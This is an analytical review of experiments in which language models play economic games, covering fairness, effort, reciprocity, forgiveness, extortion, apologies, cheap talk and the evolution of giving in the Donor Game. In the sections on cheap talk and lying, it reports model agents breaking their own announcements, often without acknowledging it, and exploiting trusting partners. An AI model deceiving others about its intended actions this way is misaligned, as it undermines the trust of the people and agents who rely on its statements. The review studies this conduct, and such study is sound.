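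In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) put ten models in the role of the player who divides the money, with 150 runs for each condition and stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. People usually offer more when the other player can refuse, around 40 per cent on average. Only five of the models did so: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more when refusal was impossible. The split doesn't follow the models' age, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is the oldest of the ten and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is among the newest.

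DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing in the dictator game. When the other player could refuse, its most common offer was one rupee, and in its written reasoning it considered how little it could offer without being turned down. If DeepSeek-R1 returned money in a trust game, it would probably be responding to the sender's gift. A model that gives generously in the dictator game might return just as much to a stingy sender, so a large return from it would be poor evidence of reciprocity.

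Who owns the money also matters. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game under four descriptions, which varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other side was a person or an AI. Average offers ranged from 7.5 per cent of the total for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 per cent for a small Llama model from Meta. People typically offer between 40 and 50 per cent.

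With $10 at stake, the larger Llama model gave away nearly all of it when it played for itself against another AI. When it advised a person dealing with another person, it suggested giving about a quarter. The wages a model offers when told "you are the employer" may therefore be a poor guide to what it would offer as a company's agent, and the choice of description could affect offers more than the choice of model. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for politeness produces the most generous offers. The smaller Llama model also became less generous as the stakes rose, while GPT-5 mini hardly changed.

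### Is an effort number effort?

The worker in a gift-exchange game chooses an effort level by picking a number. A higher number reduces a human participant's earnings, but a language model uses no more computation to write 9 than to write 1. The number moves points from the worker to the employer, so what the game calls effort is a willingness to transfer points.

Economists who distrust experiments where participants pick a number to represent their effort use real-effort tasks, such as adding figures, decoding letters or copying text. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight such tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 20 attempts at each. They compared a neutral prompt with four others that varied what the model was told about pay for correct answers and whether it was asked to behave like a human participant. Neither change had a detectable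 effect on performance.

Accuracy depended mostly on the task. Averaged over all models under the neutral prompt, it was:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding a pair of numbers that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding letters | 94.1% |
| Completing a sequence | 90.0% |
| Reading distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0% |
| Counting zeros in a table | 27.2% |
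| Solving a small sudoku | 25.0% |

These figures also show why tasks that measure human effort may not measure a model's. A score reflects effort only when trying harder would improve it. Adding numbers for an hour is tedious for a person, so the total reflects persistence, but the models added without error whether or not anyone promised them money. A patient person can easily count zeros, but most of these models could not reliably count them in an image.

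The experiment also left the models little room to improve. Belotti and colleagues set the reasoning level to "high" wherever it was adjustable, capped each answer at 2,048 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and counted longer answers as wrong. A model already near that limit can't respond to a bonus by reasoning for longer. Accuracy was also already at least 90 per cent on four of the eight tasks without any mention of money. The result is good evidence that promising money won't improve accuracy under such settings, but weaker evidence about models that control how many tokens they use.

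Payment for each correct answer is an incentive, whereas a gift comes before the work and carries no conditions. A worker who reciprocates will try harder after a generous flat wage, even though the wage is already guaranteed. Belotti and colleagues did not set out to test this. The models did not respond to piece rates, which makes a response to a gift seem less likely, but a model could in principle have learned to answer a generous employer more carefully without having learned to try harder for pay.

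A stated loss of points can still change what a model chooses. In Malenfant's own game, several models were less likely to look up a fact that would protect a teammate when the lookup required more points. A model that reads "effort costs you 4 points" can include those points in a calculation, much as it would in an exercise about someone else's money. The chosen-effort games therefore give information about how an agent will trade off stated gains and losses, but they don't show that an agent praised and well paid by its employer will check its work one more time.

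For a deployed agent, computation is the closest thing to costly effort. Extra tokens, searches and checks take time and money, though someone other than the model pays. In the experiments by Belotti and colleagues, even GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for the highest accuracy, cost under 25 cents for 20 answers. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) builds a theory of employment on this cost. The worker is a contractor who runs language models and secretly chooses which model to use and how large a token budget to give it. The employer sees only the quality of the output and pays the contractor a share of its value. More tokens improve quality, but by less and less.

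The central result is that the contractor switches to the better model once its own share of the value is large enough. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents. A cheap model costs 1 cent per attempt and is right 60 per cent of the time, and a better one costs 6 cents and is right 85 per cent of the time. Switching adds 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 cents of value and 5 cents of cost. The contractor gains from the switch only if its share s satisfies 12.5s ≥ 5, which means s must be at least 0.4. Below that, the employer gets the cheap model, although switching would make the two sides 7.5 cents better off in total.

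Sreenivas and Larson calibrated their theory with open-weight models on two sets of test questions. They then let simple learning algorithms play both employer and contractor, and these settled close to the predicted contract. The algorithms adjusted their choices to the rewards they received, but a language model that reads about a reward in a prompt may not change its conduct in response. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore counts a contract as an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it, and says designers should measure that response instead of assuming it.

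The same measurement would suit gift exchange. An experimenter could let a model decide how many tokens to use and how many checks to run on a real task, vary a flat wage that the model keeps regardless of what it does, and record both its effort and the quality of the work. The control prompt would need to mention the same sum of money without making it a gift, since a number in the prompt can alter a model's behaviour by itself. If effort rose only when the money was a gift, the model would be reciprocating with work that is useful to its employer.

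## Repeated games: how models answer betrayal and generosity

Most of the workers in the wage experiments met each employer once. Agents that trade for a company will often meet the same partner again, and the usual model of such dealings is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game in which J meant cooperating and F meant defecting. Each round brings these points, with your score first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
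|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always earns more in the current round, so cooperation lasts only if players respond to each other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A more forgiving variant, tit-for-two-tats, defects only after two defections in a row. Permanent retaliation, the harsh rule from the donation game, defects in every round after the partner's first defection.

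Suppose A and B play ten rounds with the same strategy, and B defects by accident in round 3. The table gives A's move first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Both players use | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Rounds 7–10 | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C | Keep alternating | 26 | 26 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | 27 | 32 |
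| Permanent retaliation | C, D | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 17 | 17 |

Without B's accidental defection, each player would have earned 30. Under tit-for-tat, in round 4 A copies that defection while B copies A's earlier cooperation, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. Price wars between sellers can begin in a similar way. Permanent retaliation reduces payoffs much more, because cooperation never resumes after a single slip.

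Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate after a single accidental defection, but B ends with 2 points more than without the accident. This gives a partner a reason to defect deliberately. A partner who defects every second round averages 4 points and leaves the forgiving player with 1.5. The right amount of forgiveness therefore depends on whether partners defect by mistake or to take advantage.

### GPT-4 and its successors

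In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four other models in ten-round games. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection gave each 5. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the other got nothing. When paired with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated afterward, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. It cooperated throughout with a program that always cooperated, so it behaved like a player who retaliates permanently after a single defection.

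GPT-4 scored 90 points to the program's 10 by continuing to defect, whereas returning to cooperation would have given it 72. It could score this high only because the program never retaliated.

Changes to the option labels and the currency made little difference, but information about the partner made a large one. When Akata and colleagues mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds.

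Cooperation rates among the 25 models Affonso tested ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot games. Google's rate rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so the fall doesn't describe the company's models as a whole.

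Like GPT-4, Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated right after its partner defected. But it nearly always cooperated after its partner cooperated, which is closer to tit-for-tat than to permanent retaliation, where a player never cooperates again after a defection. These results are averages over many partners, so they can't show how the model would treat a partner who defected once and then stopped.

Forgiveness also depends on how many past rounds an agent sees. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models in games of up to 500 rounds and varied the number of earlier rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6 per cent when it saw eighty. A defection stays in an eighty-round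 history, along with all the retaliation that followed, long after it would have dropped out of a two-round history.

Liu and colleagues tested whether long prompts themselves reduced cooperation by keeping the length the same and replacing the real history with an invented record of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so length was not the sole cause. But this doesn't show that the agents had been holding grudges, because any agent that reciprocates would cooperate with a partner whose record showed only cooperation.

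The researchers also trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in a single game. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games. Since 98 per cent of such reasoning ended in a cooperative choice, the model may have learned mainly to cooperate, and less to think ahead.

### Generous and extortionate partners

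A partner can also be unfair without defecting all the time. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open-weight models play 30 rounds against either extortionate or generous programs. The programs came from a 2014 experiment in which people kept cooperating with generous partners but withheld cooperation from extortionate ones.

Each program picks its next move at random, with odds that depend on the last round. The strongly extortionate one opens with defection. It cooperates 69.2 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 53.8 per cent of the time after exploiting a cooperative partner, and never after the partner has defected. Against someone who always cooperates, the share of rounds q in which it cooperates settles where

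q = 0.692q + 0.538(1 − q),

so q is about 0.636. The cooperator then averages 3 × 0.636 = 1.91 points a round, and the extortionist 1.91 + 5 × 0.364 = 3.73. Compared with the 1 point each would get from mutual defection, the extortionist gains three times as much as its partner.

The strongly generous program opens with cooperation and always cooperates after the partner has done so. Even after the partner defects, it still cooperates 18 per cent of the time if it had cooperated itself and 36 per cent if both had defected. The long-run averages per round are:

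| The agent | Against strong extortion (agent, program) | Against strong generosity (agent, program) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91, 3.73 | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 2.23, 0.69 |

An agent that only maximizes its own points should therefore cooperate with both programs. Refusing to cooperate with the extortionist lowers the agent's score by 0.91 points a round and the extortionist's by 2.73. This makes refusal a form of costly punishment, in which a player gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another player's.

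Jung and colleagues use two measures. The generosity gap is the agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The drop after exploitation is

P(C after CC) − P(C after CD),

where the agent's own move comes first in each pair. It compares how often the agent cooperates after mutual cooperation with how often it does so after cooperating alone. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 on both measures. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on the drop and, given the programs' odds, about 0.9 on the gap. Permanent retaliation also scores 1 on the drop, so this measure can't separate a player who forgives from one who never does.

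| Model | Generosity gap | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B with a reminder about the long run | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B (chat) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |

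Qwen3 punished exploitation almost as reliably as tit-for-tat but often failed to sustain cooperation with generous partners. Its written reasoning suggests that it treated the partner's chance of cooperating as fixed, even though the partner's next move depended on its own. In one game, it called this chance p, calculated an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, and defected. The calculation is correct for a single round but not for repeated play. A reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total brought Qwen3 close to tit-for-tat, even though it added no information about the payoffs or the partner.

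Jung and colleagues describe the chat models' behaviour as passive compliance that invites exploitation. That judgement is a little harsh on steady cooperation, because the prompt asked for the highest total score and steady cooperation earns it against both generous and extortionate partners. But neither reciprocity nor self-interest explains why Llama-3.1 cooperated less with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and more after exploitation than after mutual cooperation.

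A group experiment gave similar results. Five copies of a model played each other in pairs, and in some groups the researchers told two copies to be forgiving cooperators. This raised cooperation among the other three by about 14 points for Qwen3 and 12 for DeepSeek, but lowered it for the chat models, by 12 points for Llama-3.1 and 9 for Gemma. All of these models are small, and the leading models may behave differently.

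### Do apologies need payment?

A tit-for-tat feud continues until someone breaks the pattern, which people often do by apologising. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether apologising works between two copies of the same model, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told both copies the outcome of an invented previous round. Each copy could then apologise in up to 30 words, and chose its next move after seeing the other's message. Points were penalties, so a copy that defected while the other cooperated received none and its victim received 10.

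When the apology was only words, the victim often failed to cooperate even though the exploiter did. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had exploited the other copy, and then cooperated in 96 and 99 per cent of cases respectively. Their victims cooperated in only 66 and 46 per cent. After mutual defection, by contrast, both copies cooperated nearly every time these models apologised. Words may be enough when both sides are at fault, but the two models apologised so consistently that there is no comparison group without apologies.

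Claude sometimes stayed silent after exploiting its partner. When it apologised, Claude went on to cooperate in 73 per cent of cases and its partner in 76 per cent, compared with 41 and 46 per cent without an apology.

A second experiment let the apologiser take over some of the victim's penalty. These are the results after one-sided exploitation, with 30 trials for each model:

| Model | Apologies with payment | Followed by mutual cooperation | Apologies without payment | Followed by mutual cooperation |
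|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 | 1 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 | 22 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 | 0 | – |

The Gemini trials provide the best evidence that payment matters. The exploiter cooperated in all 30 trials, so the whole difference came from the victims, who cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment but only 4 of the 22 without one. Payments averaged 5 points, enough to split a penalty of 10 evenly. But the exploiter chose when to pay, so something else about those 8 trials could have made the victims more willing to cooperate. Assigning payments at random would show whether the payments themselves made the difference.

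Payment clearly wasn't enough to secure cooperation for the other two models. Mistral always paid, and its victims still defected in 29 of 30 trials. Claude's apologies preceded mutual cooperation less often when it paid than when it didn't. Some of these failures look like confusion about the game, because both models sometimes proposed that the two sides choose the defecting option and called this cooperation. An agent that reads such a message has little reason to trust the accompanying payment.

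### Messages and broken promises

Agents can also talk before they act. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free and non-binding. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of small open-weight models exchange one sentence before each of ten rounds. Averaged over four games, agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate fell from 85 to 13 per cent for Qwen 2.5 and from 52 to 36 per cent for Falcon 3. Mutual cooperation became more common in all four games.

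The content of the messages explains only part of this. In a follow-up that replayed recorded games, Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text. This text steadied Falcon about as much as the real message, and had a little more than half the real message's steadying effect on Qwen. When they attributed the unrelated text to the partner, however, all four models became less steady than with no message.

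Agents can cooperate more after exchanging messages and still break their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models that it had made an announcement, then let it act privately in one of six one-shot games. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and most did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This figure probably overstates bad faith, since the models hadn't chosen the promises. Some departures also harm nobody. In one game, a bar is pleasant only when fewer than half the players go, so a player who announces a visit and then stays away from a crowded bar helps the others.

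In a later experiment the agents wrote their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five play ten rounds of the same six games. Whether agents kept their word depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Few broken announcements | Many broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (reward set by the group's lowest effort) | 61.9% (one player must pay or all lose) |
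| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (reward set by the group's lowest effort) | 96.7% (diners split a bill) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing in a shared lake) | 98.6% (crowded bar) |

In the games where agents broke the most announcements, their private plans had usually already included the break, so few of these were last-minute changes.

The bill-splitting game shows why the share of broken promises is a poor measure of harm. Each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal, because the others pay most of the extra cost. Each scores 3 points if all five order cheap meals, but only 2 if all order expensive ones. A group of GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, which left everyone with 2 points. Llama agents broke their promises just as often, but they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, and averaged 2.99 points.

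Serious exploitation appeared when Shi and colleagues mixed the models. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but they ordered expensive meals anyway. If Llama had also ordered the expensive meal, everyone would have scored 2, so trusting the others lowered its score by 1.18 points a round with GPT-5.2 and 1.98 with Claude.

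The gap lasted all ten rounds, although Llama saw every order after each round. A tit-for-tat player would have stopped ordering cheaply after the first round. Llama reciprocated what its partners announced instead of what they ordered, and letting it speak last, after hearing the others, increased its losses. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, neither exploited the other. Both began with false announcements, but within four rounds both were honestly announcing expensive meals, though they still weren't cooperating. In the other games, the gaps between models were much smaller.

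### Norm, memorised strategy or calculation?

A model that copies its partner's last move may be following a norm, repeating advice from its training text, or calculating that copying benefits it. A model following a norm should still copy in the last round, whereas one calculating its own benefit should stop. The calculating model should also play the same way when the game changes but the incentives don't.

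Some agents appear to copy their partner's last move when they are doing something else. Without messages, Lorè and colleagues' Qwen and Granite agents changed their move in nearly every round, as players in a tit-for-tat feud do. But in such a feud, one player cooperates while the other defects. In the two games where the researchers broke down the pattern, most of the alternating pairs switched together between joint cooperation and joint defection, which two tit-for-tat players can't do. The agents may simply have avoided repeating their own last answer.

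In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Han, Huynh and colleagues also found that an agent's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. In their main test, they multiplied every penalty in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by a single factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, but cooperation shifted substantially, and in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told to be selfish than if told to be cooperative.

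These results are hard to explain as calculation. They are weaker evidence against a norm, since people's cooperation also varies with the stakes. But a norm wouldn't explain why selfish agents cooperated more.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied Qwen 2.5 models in a game where four players contribute to a shared pot. The models contributed more when the prompt described an indefinite future than when it gave a fixed number of rounds, but they didn't cut back in a round marked as the last. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response suited to the type of game rather than reason backward from its end. In Affonso's final round, Gemini 3 Pro switched completely to defection, which looks much more like calculation.

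Extortion also helps distinguish the explanations, because a calculating player who understood the program would give in to it. With the reminder, Qwen3 played almost like tit-for-tat and gave up points by refusing to give in. That fits a norm or a memorised strategy better than calculation, though Qwen3 couldn't see the program's rule and may never have discovered that giving in would earn more points.

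The evidence of a norm is perhaps strongest for Claude Opus 4.6, which still cooperated in more than half of Affonso's final rounds. But a memorised strategy that doesn't depend on the number of rounds left, like the one Teo attributes to Qwen 2.5, would produce the same result.

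## Giving to strangers: the Donor Game over ten generations

Tit-for-tat works only when the same agents meet repeatedly. An agent that meets a new stranger each time can benefit from its gifts only through indirect reciprocity, in which others learn how it has behaved and give to it in return.

### Image scoring and its weakness

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) presents a simple model of indirect reciprocity. Players meet in random pairs, and one player in each pair decides whether to give up c so that the other gains b. Each player has an image score, which starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. Discriminating players help only those whose score is high enough. In one simulation, 100 players had about 2.5 encounters each per generation, and the more successful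 ones left more offspring. After 166 generations, all of them followed the rule of helping anyone with a score of 0 or more.

Suppose everyone else discriminates, and a donor knows a stranger's record with probability q. Refusing to give today saves you c. The next time you could receive something, the donor knows about your refusal with probability q and then withholds b. Giving therefore pays only if

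qb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the record more than a third of the time. This condition has the same form as the threshold δ ≥ c/b for direct reciprocity, but q, the chance of knowing the record, replaces δ, the chance of meeting again. Nowak and Sigmund's fuller model also requires the average number of rounds to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), so that there are enough encounters for a reputation to matter. This threshold is 2 if donors know every record and 5 if they know half.

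The condition is harder to meet in larger groups. When about ten onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of all strategies in populations of 20, 47 per cent in populations of 50 and 18 per cent in populations of 100.

Image scoring also has a flaw that better information doesn't fix. A player who refuses to help a free rider loses a point, just as the free rider did, while a player who helps everybody keeps a perfect score. In a population without free riders, discriminating and indiscriminate givers earn the same, so the indiscriminate ones can become more common by chance. If the share of discriminating players falls below about c/(qb) in a long game, free riders can invade. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, discriminating players eventually drove the free riders out again, and the cycle repeated endlessly. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas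 of indirect reciprocity* (Okada, 2020) explains that theorists call indiscriminate givers second-order free riders because they leave punishing free riders to others.

### Justified punishment

The remedy is to judge a refusal by who was on the receiving end. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically through rules that label each player good or bad, and found eight that sustain full cooperation and resist invasion by any rare alternative. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, set out these "leading eight" in full. For a donor in good standing, they compare with a simple good-or-bad version of image scoring as follows:

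| What the donor does | Donor's new label under image scoring | Donor's new label under the leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to a good recipient | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good |
| Gives to a bad recipient | Good | Good under four norms, bad under the other four |

The third row is justified punishment. Under all eight norms, good donors should refuse bad recipients, and bad donors can regain a good reputation by giving to good recipients. Indiscriminate givers lose their advantage because helping a bad recipient earns them a bad reputation under four of the norms, and under the other four they give away resources that a discriminating player can keep without losing reputation.

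Human behaviour largely fits these principles, according to Glynatsi and colleagues, though the evidence is mixed on whether people excuse a justified refusal. Okada adds that the excuse works only when onlookers agree that the recipient had a bad reputation. If each person judges the recipient privately, a justified refusal can look like meanness. Cooperation can survive this disagreement if observers also think well of those who help people with bad reputations.

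### Twelve agents, twelve rounds, ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether LLM agents would develop such norms without instructions to do so. They used a version of the Donor Game in which donors choose how much to give:

1. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, read the rules. Each then writes a one-sentence strategy.
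2. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, a program pairs donors with recipients. The donor gives any amount, and the recipient gets double. Donors and recipients swap roles in the next round.
3. Before deciding, the donor sees a trace of up to three earlier gifts: the share of its resources that the recipient, A, gave to B in the previous round, what B gave to C in the round before, and what C gave to D before that.
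4. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive and the program discards the rest.
5. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each modifies this advice into a strategy of its own. The twelve then play again, for ten generations in all.

The agents have little opportunity for direct reciprocity, because the prompt contains no memory of past dealings with the recipient. Vallinder and Hughes say that no agent meets an earlier partner again, but some must, because twelve agents who always swap roles have only six possible partners each over twelve rounds.

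The highest possible average comes from everyone giving everything. In round one, six donors hand over 10 units each, and each recipient ends with 10 + 20 = 30. The donors have nothing, so the average is 15. From then on, the agents who hold all the wealth are always the next donors, and their gifts double it. Eleven doublings give

15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720.

The last recipients would then have 61,440 each, and the last donors would have nothing. To keep the order of play from deciding who survives, each generation plays the game twice so that every agent is a final recipient once, and the program ranks agents by their average score.

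Gifts compound, so modest differences in generosity produce enormous differences in wealth. If every agent gave the same share of its resources in every round, the rules would produce these averages:

| Share given in every round | Average after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

### Results for three models of 2024

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three. Only Claude's average wealth rose over the generations. Gemini's rose in several runs and then crashed, and GPT-4o's declined slightly in all five. In a conference version with the same title, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plot Claude's runs on a scale marked up to 6,000 units, Gemini's up to 600 and GPT-4o's up to 40. By the table above, 40 units corresponds to giving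 about a fifth each time and 6,000 to giving a little over four fifths. The models therefore differed much less in generosity than in wealth.

Claude succeeded in three of its five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some threshold will end in mutual defection. The support for this is slight, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failures would have the two lowest starting points one time in ten. Vallinder and Hughes also plot ten further Claude runs, which could be used to test the idea.

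Starting dispositions also mattered in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), where agents shared a natural resource that overuse could exhaust. In a harsh environment, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when prompted to start out altruistic than when prompted to start out selfish. The experimenters chose those dispositions, whereas in the Donor Game the difference arose by chance among copies of one model.

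In each model's best run, the average share given rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. The strategies also became longer and more complicated. An early GPT-4o strategy starts with a donation of 20 per cent, while a late one starts with 6 per cent, with the aim of "strategic resource preservation".

An early Claude strategy begins with "a moderate donation of 40%" and then gives the average of the three shares in the trace, keeping the gift between 10 and 70 per cent. A late strategy begins with "a 62% donation". It then takes a weighted average ("76% on A's donation, 19% on B's, 5% on C's"), adds 19 percentage points and caps the gift at 89 per cent. A recipient who gave less than 24 per cent gets a smaller gift, but never less than 25 per cent.

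These details change whether giving pays. Suppose you hold 100 units, everyone else gives 60 per cent, and the next donor you meet also holds 100 units. Leaving out the late rule's small random and time-based adjustments, you would end the next round with:

| Next donor's rule | You give 60 | You give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 + 120 = 160 | 100 + 80 = 180 |
| Late | 40 + 158 = 198 | 100 + 50 = 150 |

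Under the early rule, your own gift makes up only a third of the average, so free riding earns more. Under the late rule, your gift has more than twice the weight, and giving earns more. The next donor has just received a gift and is usually richer than you, which improves the return on giving under both rules. In a society that gives 60 per cent, giving then roughly breaks even under the early rule. Vallinder and Hughes chose the two agents at random, but two sentences, one from each end of the experiment, are too little evidence to show what the whole population was doing.

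### Did the agents excuse justified refusals?

The trace contains enough information for justified punishment, because a donor can see both that A gave little and whether B deserved more. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the trace to A's gift alone, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and Gemini's gains disappeared. Multiplying gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 left the overall pattern unchanged. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the extra links in the trace may allow more complex norms, or may simply show the donor how generous agents generally are.

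The late Claude strategy supports the second explanation. Suppose A gave B 30 per cent, and C gave 60. The rule awards A about 47 per cent if B had given 10 per cent, and about 62 if B had given 90. A rule that allowed for justified punishment would do the opposite, since giving little to a miser is more excusable than giving little to a generous person. The other two late Claude strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print also average B's gift in with A's. These agents punished low giving, but none of the three strategies clearly excuses an agent for giving little to a miser.

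The penalty was also mild, since someone who gave nothing could still expect a quarter of the next donor's wealth. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds a similar tendency in current models, which often judge reputations too leniently to prevent exploitation in the long run.

### Paying to punish

A donor loses nothing by refusing to give. In a second version of the experiment, donors could also punish recipients by spending x units to take away 2x. Spending 10 units this way destroys 30 in total, along with any growth those units could have produced. The prompt also warned agents that others might punish them.

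| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell substantially |

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude made good use of punishment, but if the percentages cover all five runs, Claude agents punished only about four times in 7,200 encounters. (Each run has 6 pairs, 12 rounds, 2 games and 10 generations, or 1,440 encounters.) Four punishments can't have made a whole society richer by themselves. The threat of punishment may have discouraged free riding, in which case agents would seldom have needed to punish. The added text in the prompt could also have changed how Claude wrote its strategies, or the five new runs could have started from more generous populations. Given how much Claude's runs varied without punishment, luck is a serious possibility.

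Gemini's losses are easier to explain, since its agents punished about a thousand times. The losses also fit an earlier theoretical result by Ohtsuki and colleagues. As *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) describes it, adding costly punishment to indirect reciprocity often lowers overall payoffs, because players can already sanction others by withholding help, at less loss to themselves. People seem to combine reputation and punishment more carefully. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, people who can both build reputations and punish do much less punishing, aim it mainly at free riders, and cooperate more efficiently.

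Newer models can overuse punishment as well. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 11 models in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. Agents bought punishment in a median of 97 per cent of runs, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on it. Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Punishment may have reduced contributions, but falling contributions could also have provoked more punishment.

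### Selection or rewriting?

Vallinder and Hughes describe the rise in giving as cultural evolution, in which agents with better strategies survive and pass them on. But in Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous than the discarded agents in only six of ten generations, which is close to what chance would produce. In GPT-4o's best run, this happened in two generations. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may therefore have tended to make strategies more generous each time it rewrote them, whether or not generosity helped agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

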